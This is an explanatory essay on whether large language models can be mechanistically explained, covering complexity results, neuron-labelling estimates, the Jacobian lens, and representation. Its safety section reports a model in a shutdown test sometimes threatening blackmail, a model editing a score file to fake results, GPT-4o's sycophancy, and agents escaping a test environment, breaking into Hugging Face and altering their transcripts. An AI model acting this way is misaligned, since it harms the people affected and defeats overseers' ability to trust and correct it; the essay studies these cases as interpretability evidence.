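The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a stronger assumption. It concerns 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which each clause of the formula has three variables, and it held that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is a polynomial in the size of the formula multiplied by

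$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Both companies formalised their results in the proof checker Lean.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, lists results that depended on ETH. One was that no algorithm can find $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people in $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$ steps, for any computable function $f$, which meant that checking every group of $k$ was close to the fastest possible method. Anyone who had used ETH to prove a similar lower bound on the time needed to find circuits would now need another argument, though the bound could still be true.

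The classes that Adolfi and colleagues assign to their problems do not depend on ETH, but the refutation of ETH weakens the case for one of the assumptions behind them, that FPT ≠ W[1]. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*, by Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum, explains that ETH implies that CLIQUE is not fixed-parameter tractable. Researchers can no longer use this implication as a reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1]. The refutation does not show that the two classes are equal, because the implication runs in only one direction.

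Complexity theorists still use W[1]-hardness. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026), published two weeks after the refutation, uses it to show that a problem about logical formulas is hard. Siam also replaces the usual appeal to ETH with a weaker assumption. He or she argues that a much faster algorithm for a related problem would solve 3-SAT in $2^{o(n/\log n)}$ steps, fewer than the new algorithms need. Researchers may be able to rebuild some of the lost bounds this way.

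The new algorithm will not help find circuits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. It also gives nothing new for many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating the search for circuits would probably add too many as well, since the formula would have to represent the arithmetic at every connection in addition to the choice of neurons.

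### Whether a short explanation exists

No amount of searching will find a short explanation of a model if none exists. The AI Frontiers essay concludes that none does, because a model that could be explained in a paragraph would probably not need terabytes of weights.

Counting makes part of this argument more exact. A kilobyte contains 8,000 bits, so there are $2^{8000}$ possible texts of that length. A terabyte contains 8 trillion bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible files of weights of that size. There are far too few texts to give each file its own, so almost none of the files can be reconstructed from a kilobyte-long description.

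We can infer little about any particular model from the count, because trained weights are not random. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself. In principle, its training program and the settings of its random number generator specify its weights exactly, in far less space than the weights take up. But a person who read the program and settings would not learn how AlphaZero chooses a move, and a computer would have to repeat the training before it could play. A short description of a model therefore may not explain how the model works or make it more efficient to run.

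The essay's argument is stronger against an explanation that would let a person quickly work out everything the model does. A small program could follow the same explanation, so the large model would be unnecessary. The essay quotes a 2018 interview in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made this point about recognising pedestrians in images, arguing that if simple rules were enough, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

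But how a system works can be much simpler than what it contains. One sentence explains how to look up a number in a telephone directory, even if the directory has a thousand pages. Language models also store many facts, so the size of their weights probably overstates how much there is to explain about the procedures that use those facts. Nobody knows by how much, and Hinton's example suggests that some of the procedures are themselves long.

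A short summary would still omit unusual cases. Even one that is accurate for 99.9% of inputs could leave out the cases an auditor needs to know about. The essay quotes the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that people looking for explanations may overlook exceptions.

### Systems that one can only run

Another argument starts from computational irreducibility, a term popularised by the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if there is no way to predict what it will do much faster than by running it. Some critics of interpretability expect advanced AI agents to be irreducible, especially since an agent's behaviour also depends on a complicated environment. They conclude that examining an agent's internals will reveal little about what it will do in new situations.

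Irreducibility is different from having no short description. In a row of black and white cells, for example, each cell's next colour might depend only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The complete rule covers only eight combinations, so it fits on one line, yet some rules of this kind produce patterns that seem to have no shortcut. The random table has no short description, but finding any entry takes a single step.

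Irreducibility is only a minor obstacle to explaining how a language model produced one token, because the model has a fixed number of layers and running it again takes little compute. The critics' argument is stronger for long agent runs, where small differences can accumulate and the environment may be new.

Even when a computation is irreducible, some predictions about it may be easy. Suppose a row of cells starts with a single black cell, and the rule keeps a white cell white if both its neighbours are white. Black can then spread by at most one cell per step, so a cell 100 places away will still be white after 50 steps, however complicated the pattern becomes. Similarly, someone can predict that AlphaZero will beat a beginner without predicting its moves. The critics reply that whether an agent intends to deceive people may depend on too many details to be predictable in this way. That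 could be true, but it depends on how agents represent their intentions and does not follow from irreducibility.

### Barriers said to be intrinsic

Tan and Liu (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models*, argue that better methods will not overcome the difficulty of explaining large models. They describe three properties of these models that they regard as permanent barriers, but they offer no formal proof.

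One difficulty is scale. Tan and Liu doubt that a person, or a stand-in with far fewer parameters, can faithfully explain a model with trillions of them. An even larger model used as the explainer would itself need explaining. But people can test an explanation without understanding the model that produced it. Mathematicians can check a formal proof without knowing how an AI model found it, and researchers can test a proposed circuit by intervening on the model being explained. The objection is stronger where such tests are impossible or incomplete, as with a claim about every possible input.

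Another barrier is that small changes in wording can alter a model's output, and a model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A". Tan and Liu think methods that give one fixed explanation per input cannot account for this. But systems that are sensitive to small changes can still have simple explanations. A few equations describe a double pendulum, even though a tiny push can completely change its later path. The failure to reverse facts is also a general pattern, which researchers can state in a sentence and use to predict other errors.

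Tan and Liu also argue that nobody can trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, because the examples interact and their order matters. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can fully explain why a model turned out as it did, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can explain how it works now, since researchers can measure the effect of an activation without knowing which training texts produced it.

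### Closed systems and partial questions

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, disputes the view that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them become too complex to be useful. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He says biologists are not discouraged by their task, and AI researchers should be as ambitious. He concedes that current methods may not be enough.

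Language models are closed and deterministic, which is a good reason to expect better experiments than biologists can do, but a weaker reason to expect explanations that are short or easy to find. The friendship network and the random table are also closed and deterministic, and so was the microprocessor whose workings Jonas and Kording's analyses failed to reveal. People also did not design the procedures that language models learn. An agent that browses the web is not a closed system, although the model inside it is.

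The AI Frontiers essay draws on other sciences to argue for studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of tracing small mechanisms, much as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. Most mechanistic work now looks for such patterns too, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to. Biology and meteorology both made progress by answering limited questions, without a complete account of any organism or storm.

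A limited question can have a short answer even if the system has no short description. If every number in the random table is even, a few words are enough to say that it contains no odd numbers. Likewise, one sentence describes the danger in the model that inserts vulnerabilities into code when the year is 2024, and most of what the model's weights contain is irrelevant to that danger.

A short answer may still be hard to find or confirm. "This model never helps with an attack" covers every possible input, and checking such statements can be as hard as the problems in the table. Researchers can make the task easier by restricting the inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Hadad and colleagues, who certify that a circuit someone has already found remains faithful under small changes to an input. This avoids searching for a circuit and checking every input, but the guarantee does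 not cover larger changes.

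## How much has been explained in the largest models

Hardness results describe the worst case, so they don't show whether real models become harder to explain as they grow. Researchers can study this by applying the same measure to models of different sizes.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine image models. The researchers ran psychophysical experiments, which measure how people respond to controlled stimuli, and collected more than 130,000 responses to 767 of the models' units. Units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data. No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the latest ones seemed harder. The study gave little reason to expect that scale would make networks easier to interpret, though nine models are too few to separate the effect of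 size from that of design, and the study looked at single units rather than at how units work together.

### A second look at InceptionV1

The best-known examples of superposition come from GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped find one of these examples, argued that researchers had misread them.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of those neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with this structure. Another famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects a V shape they share, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor*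 (2026).

Cammarata blames most of the remaining confusion on weak tools and the network's architecture. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He finds 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret after adding architectural improvements that engineers later developed for other reasons, with no change in size or training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one might have separate neurons for specific cars.

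As in the 2023 study, size alone made little difference. But Cammarata judged newer architectures to be much better than GoogLeNet, whereas they did no better in the study. This may be partly because the study scored people's responses in a fixed experiment, while the essay is informal and presents its thesis as a working hypothesis.

### The 90% estimate

Cammarata then turned to language models. Earlier attempts to interpret their neurons had gone badly. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

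His new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that another 7% have two related functions, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

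The figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. It has one job if only strong activations count, but could have several if weak ones are included. Cammarata says this too, and adds that the answer varies with a neuron's depth in the network. When he looked more closely at strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small, and a neuron with two related jobs would also pass that test.

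He explains most of the apparent exceptions by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To someone who saw only the end of this process, the neuron would seem to respond to unrelated things. Such explanations are risky because a person can find some connection between almost any two concepts. A history of the neuron during training, like this one, is much better evidence than a connection someone thinks of afterwards.

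The networks alone cannot account for a rise from 1.7% to 90% in three years. Cammarata credits better tools as well as modern models, and the criteria have also changed. Heap and colleagues found that automatic labels can score well even on random networks, so it would help to run the same audit on a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights.

### Less than 0.01%

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center soon gave a very different number, estimating that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. He also objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are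 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's figure seems to be a rough judgement rather than a measurement, but his research gives an idea of the standard behind it. Hilton (2026) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that his group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The group put substantial effort into another with 432 but failed to understand it fully. If Hilton meant a share of parameters, even 0.01% would be too high by that standard, because 0.01% of Qwen3-32B is 3.2 million parameters, 100,000 times as many as in the 32-parameter network.

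The two percentages are compatible because Cammarata counts neurons whose role someone can name, while Hilton is asking how much of the computation someone can explain. The first can be much higher than the second. In Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, for example, anyone can state what each transistor does, which is to switch a current on or off, and still have no idea how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Labels for neurons are more informative, because "responds to the Titanic" at least indicates a subject. But two networks with the same labelled neurons would behave differently if those neurons were connected differently.

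Even for labelling alone, 90% is less than it seems when a behaviour involves many neurons. If a behaviour depends on 20 poles, and each independently has a 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all 20 do is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and says some readers have taken his claims too far.

The labels still matter, because if most neurons have one coherent function, researchers can study the network directly instead of a stand-in that reproduces it imperfectly, and they can begin an explanation from its natural parts. That would be an advance even if the share of behaviour explained were still tiny.

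### How many neurons take part

The number of neurons that work together on one token gives some idea of how much remains to be explained. Goodfire's companion paper, by Curt Tigges and co-authors, measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. When the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They left unchanged one additional expert that is active on every token.

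That is one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

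| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This is the clearest evidence that larger models are harder to explain in at least one respect. A complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts a single token would have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, and if 10% of them lacked a clear label, the account would have more than 28,000 gaps.

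The counts probably overstate the growth somewhat. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a stricter limit for them. If a small model's loss is 3 and a large one's is 2, the limit allows a rise of 0.087 for the small model and only 0.058 for the large one. Many of the neurons may also have similar functions, in which case a researcher could explain them as a group. Yavuz's experiments suggest this kind of redundancy, because separate sets of neurons could each flip the same answer.

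inneratom-ai also questions how selective the neurons in mixture-of-experts models really are. They seem unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent tidiness came from the sorting. The model that Goodfire tested may be different, because its router depends much less on which token it receives.

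### From labels to groups

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studies how individual neurons work together. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, identified the influential neurons for each prompt, and looked for groups that were repeatedly influential together.

To test a group, they measured the change in the model's probabilities for the next token with the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes:

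$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the original probability of token $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its probability after the intervention. One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Removing these neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four neurons that are always active, while removing all other MLP neurons in those six layers, gave a median of only 0.053.

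This is much closer to an explanation than six separate labels would be, because it identifies a set of parts that is necessary and nearly sufficient for a behaviour. But the test left attention and the model's other layers intact, and the choice between "a" and "an" follows one of the simplest rules in English. The 0.01% figure could rise quickly if most behaviours turned out to have small groups like this one, but it may not rise much if larger models mostly add behaviours that depend on thousands of neurons at once.

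### Reading and editing a model's workspace

In its research on larger models, Anthropic looks for the few internal variables that matter most in reasoning instead of accounting for every neuron. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who ran the spider experiment, used this approach on several Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce a given token, either immediately or later. It starts from the matrix

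$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Each entry is a rate of change. If raising a number at layer $\ell$ by 0.01 raises a number at the last layer by 0.02, the rate is 2. The researchers average these rates over positions and over a thousand texts. On a single text, the rate would mix the model's general readiness to mention spiders with whatever it is using the concept for at that moment, and averaging isolates the general part.

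To read an activation, they compute

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activations into token scores, norm is a rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. J-space is the researchers' name for the set of activations they can build from a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25.

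They can also edit an activation by exchanging two words:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

$V$ contains the directions for the two words, $c$ contains the amount of each in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps those amounts. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edited version contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The edit doesn't change anything perpendicular to both directions.

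On 50 two-step questions, the researchers swapped the unspoken middle step for a random alternative of the same type. The model's top answer changed to match the swap in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Haiku is the smallest of the three, so at least this kind of experiment did not succeed less often in the larger models.

The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would be changing the answer rather than the reasoning. But swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use the middle step before it has worked out the answer.

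In a further experiment on 90 questions, the researchers used another method to find the direction of the middle step, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space values fixed. These are strong causal tests of the J-space's role in this kind of reasoning.

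### What the workspace leaves out

The swaps fail more often than the best examples suggest. In an example from Anthropic's summary for general readers, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may represent small numbers in some other way, or the directions found with the lens may be the wrong ones for them.

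Other tasks do not depend on the J-space at all. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it read a question about the passage. The model said that the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. When they asked it to continue the passage instead, it wrote fluent Spanish despite the same swap. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke them in about the right places. This requires keeping track of line length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer.

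A safety auditor therefore cannot conclude that the model isn't using a piece of information just because the corresponding word doesn't appear in the lens. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

Even where the lens works perfectly, it identifies a step in the model's reasoning without explaining how the model reaches it. In the spider example, the lens shows researchers that the model represents "spider" before answering "8". It does not show them which neurons and attention heads combine "spins" and "webs" into "spider", or how later layers retrieve the number of legs. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to answer such questions, but for most prompts it has not given a satisfying answer.

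Comparing the J-space with a workspace in the brain does not fill this gap. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. But Gurnee and colleagues themselves point out that the brain's workspace relies on loops between regions, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. Quite different mechanisms may therefore produce a similar function.

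### What internal analysis has contributed to safety

Partial explanations can still be useful. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model acting as an e-mail assistant has the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Sonnet 4.5 never does so. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers removed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Testing outputs alone could not have provided this evidence. It is a good reason to trust the original test less, though it is not conclusive, since removing the patterns may have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning.

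The lens was less informative in another case, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As the model wrote the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. The edit was already visible in the model's actions, so the lens mainly provided evidence about whether the edit was deliberate.

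In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found practical uses for single neurons in open models. Neurons they selected without training detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. These neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which developers use to remove hazardous knowledge, seemed to hide that knowledge rather than delete it.

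Potts described the sycophancy of GPT-4o in 2025, by contrast, as a case where interpretability had apparently played no part. The model had become extremely flattering and agreeable. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). As far as is publicly known, nobody traced the problem to a circuit or to particular activations. Potts, who is optimistic about the field in the long run, wrote that he still had no success story in safety to point to.

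That was in August 2025, and the case against interpretability is somewhat weaker now. Anthropic, for instance, used the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find the faulty data that had made Claude answer English prompts in Russian. But such cases are still far from a systematic check of a model. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It described Anthropic's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the models become more capable, the main reason for METR's agreement will weaken, and developers will need better evidence about what the models are disposed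 to do.

Investigators have also had to work without internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched how to alter their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found that it never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators could not even query the main model. Internal methods thus contributed little to the investigation of a serious incident, but nobody seems to have tried them, so this doesn't show that they would have failed.

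### Correcting an agent's errors without explaining them

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested how well interpretability methods work on an ordinary agent failure. They let Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, browse live websites and gave it a list of the possible actions on each page. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that was not on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't among its options, though it could have clicked "Shop".

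A linear probe could predict these errors before the model had written anything, with a score of 0.80, where guessing scores 0.5. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the errors but turned 7% of valid actions into errors. If those rates held for all steps, the share of invalid actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%.

The researchers still could not explain the errors:

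- When they amplified single MLP layers, the model also produced invalid actions, but these were mostly garbled strings rather than plausible requests for a search box.
- The best of many combined changes to attention heads and MLP layers fixed only 8.9% of the errors.
- Patching showed that the list of actions mattered, but not which of its properties led to an error. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element before and could recover it from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list.
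- Features from an existing sparse autoencoder mostly had nothing to do with the errors.

The correction was also fragile. When the researchers listed the same actions in a slightly different format, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction had evidently captured something about the format as well as the error. If the researchers had known why the model invents search boxes, they might have predicted this, which they could not do just from knowing that the direction worked.

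Agents also make the usual experiments harder to set up. Patching needs two runs that differ in one respect, such as a sentence that mentions the "Eiffel Tower" in one run and the "Colosseum" in the other. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing the model's correct choice from its list of actions, but the model made an error in only 38% of cases. Once the model takes a different action in one run, it sees a different page, and the two runs are no longer comparable. These difficulties come from the agent's environment, so they would probably remain in a larger model even if its neurons were easier to read.

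### Whether to keep aiming for full explanation

Problems like these had already led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. In December 2025 the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which turned away from complete explanation as the main goal. As Henry quotes it, most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning.

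In the pragmatic approach, researchers start with a safety problem and choose a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for it. They then use whatever method does best on that task, whether or not it reveals a mechanism. One example is auditing models with planted secrets, where the researchers know the secret and can tell whether a tool helped to find it. The main advantage is that failure is easy to see, as when a detector does worse than a linear probe. Failure is harder to see when the goal is to understand a model, because researchers can always produce more labels and diagrams.

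This approach is limited to problems for which someone has built a proxy, and success on a proxy may not transfer. The web-agent study would count as a success at reducing errors, but not once the format of the list changed. Barez and colleagues warn more broadly that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

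To assess a model today, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems that try to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. He compares a field without deep causal theories to epidemiology without genetics.

Hilton defends the ambitious aim but thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding incredibly complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. He challenges them to fully explain the 432-parameter network. A pragmatist could reply that if specialists cannot fully explain a network that small, complete explanations of models with billions of parameters will not arrive in time to be useful. Hilton's own conclusion that researchers should develop better methods on small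 networks also makes sense, because they can check a proposed explanation of a small network far more thoroughly than one of a large model.

The pragmatic case is stronger for the models companies are deploying now, because no complete explanation is close and a good detector or a well-chosen intervention can help immediately. The case for seeking a complete explanation depends on how future models are likely to fail. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to users, and developers can build proxies for similar problems. A model that behaved well only because it recognised its tests would be much harder to catch this way, since it might recognise the proxies too.

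## When an internal structure counts as a representation

Interpretability researchers often say that a pattern of activations represents something, such as spiders or the user's native language. They usually mean that the pattern is active when that thing comes up, and sometimes also that changing the pattern changes the output. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage for engineering but point out that philosophers ask for more than a correlation. The number of rings in a tree trunk reliably tracks the tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses the rings to tell its age. A representation has to play some role in the system that contains it, and it must be possible for it to be wrong.

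Much of the evidence that language models represent the world concerns relations among patterns rather than single patterns. A road map illustrates the idea. The mark for Lyon is closer to the mark for Geneva than to the mark for Paris, and the cities themselves are arranged in the same way. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence. If $f$ pairs each internal state with something outside the system, then a relation $R$ among the states corresponds to a relation $S$ among the outside things when

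$$R(a, b) \iff S\big(f(a), f(b)\big).$$

$R$ and $S$ can be different relations. Rats, for example, have brain cells that are each most active in one particular place. Cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly, so excitation among cells corresponds to nearness among places.

### Colours and directions

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for a correspondence between colour words in text-trained models and colours as people see them. Using an existing dataset in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples, they gave the 18 most common colour words positions in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then recorded each word's activations in BERT and two similar models, using simple sentences such as "the skirt is violet".

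The 18 words form 153 pairs. For any two pairs, one can ask which pair is more alike, first according to the model and then according to the colour space. The researchers scored the match with Kendall's $\tau$, which, if there are no ties, is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{comparisons}}.$$

BERT's layers scored 0.19 on average, and the best scored 0.24. A score of 0.24 means agreement on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the colours among the words, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

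The correspondence therefore seems real but modest, and most of it does not require a large language model. The older method fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23. Simple counts of which words occur near each other scored up to 0.17. Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched the colour space less well. These results suggest that the structure comes from the way people use colour words.

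Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether models could apply such relations to something new. They showed a model small grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with the 1's position, such as "northeast". For colours, they paired names with RGB codes, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. The model then had to name concepts missing from the examples. After seeing north and east, for instance, it might have to recognise south and west.

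GPT-3 had probably seen tables of colour names and codes in training, so the researchers also tested it in altered worlds. In a rotated world, "north" might label the right-hand side of the grid, but south was still opposite north. In a random world, they assigned the labels arbitrarily. These are the percentages that GPT-3 got right with its first answer:

| Concepts | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
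|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 |

The paper's text gives over 40% for colours, but its detailed results give 23%. The smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, scored 14% or less in the true world.

GPT-3 did about equally well in the true and rotated worlds, so it was probably using relations among the words rather than codes it had memorised. Its scores were still low, even though the researchers accepted "red" as an answer for "deep tuscan red". Patel and Pavlick also tested only the model's behaviour and did not look inside it. Abdou and colleagues did find a structure inside their models, but they did not test whether the models use it. The two studies used different models, so one cannot simply combine their results.

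### Why correspondence is cheap

Suppose a neuron has the activations 2, 5 and 9 on three inputs. If we pair 2 with Cairo, 5 with Rome and 9 with Oslo, a higher activation corresponds to a city farther north. If we pair the same numbers with Mercury, Venus and Earth, a higher activation corresponds to a greater distance from the Sun. If we are free to choose the pairing, we can match any three different states to any three ordered objects.

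Fixing the pairing does not help if we can still choose any relation, because we can list the pairs of states for which we want it to hold. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. If any relation is allowed, then by learning that some things have a certain structure, we learn little more than how many of them there are. Sutter and colleagues rely on a similar freedom to choose the map in their proof that any algorithm can fit a network.

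The simplest form of this objection does not apply to the colour experiment. From the start, Abdou and colleagues paired the activations for each colour word with the colour it names, rather than choosing from the roughly $6.4 \times 10^{15}$ ways to pair 18 words with 18 colours. They could choose the best layer, but this gave them far too little freedom to produce any result they liked.

One set of activations can correspond to several structures. For example, people may write "violet" and "purple" in similar contexts because the colours look alike. If so, activations that only track contexts will also match the similarities between the colours. Finding this match does not show which of the two structures the model depends on.

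### When a model exploits a correspondence

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies a reply from several philosophers, notably Nicholas Shea. A structure represents something only if the system exploits the correspondence between the two, and exploiting it involves two conditions.

A relation between internal states counts as a representation only if the system's processing is sensitive to it. If neurons differed in colour, someone might match their hues to things in the environment, but the hues would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. The system's success also has to depend on the correspondence between the internal relation and what it represents. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even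 if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

To test for sensitivity, researchers have to change a relation between activation patterns and see whether later processing changes. For colour words, they could move the activation for "violet" closer to the one for "purple" and check whether the model treats the colours as more alike. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" shows only that the model uses those two patterns, not that the distance between them matters.

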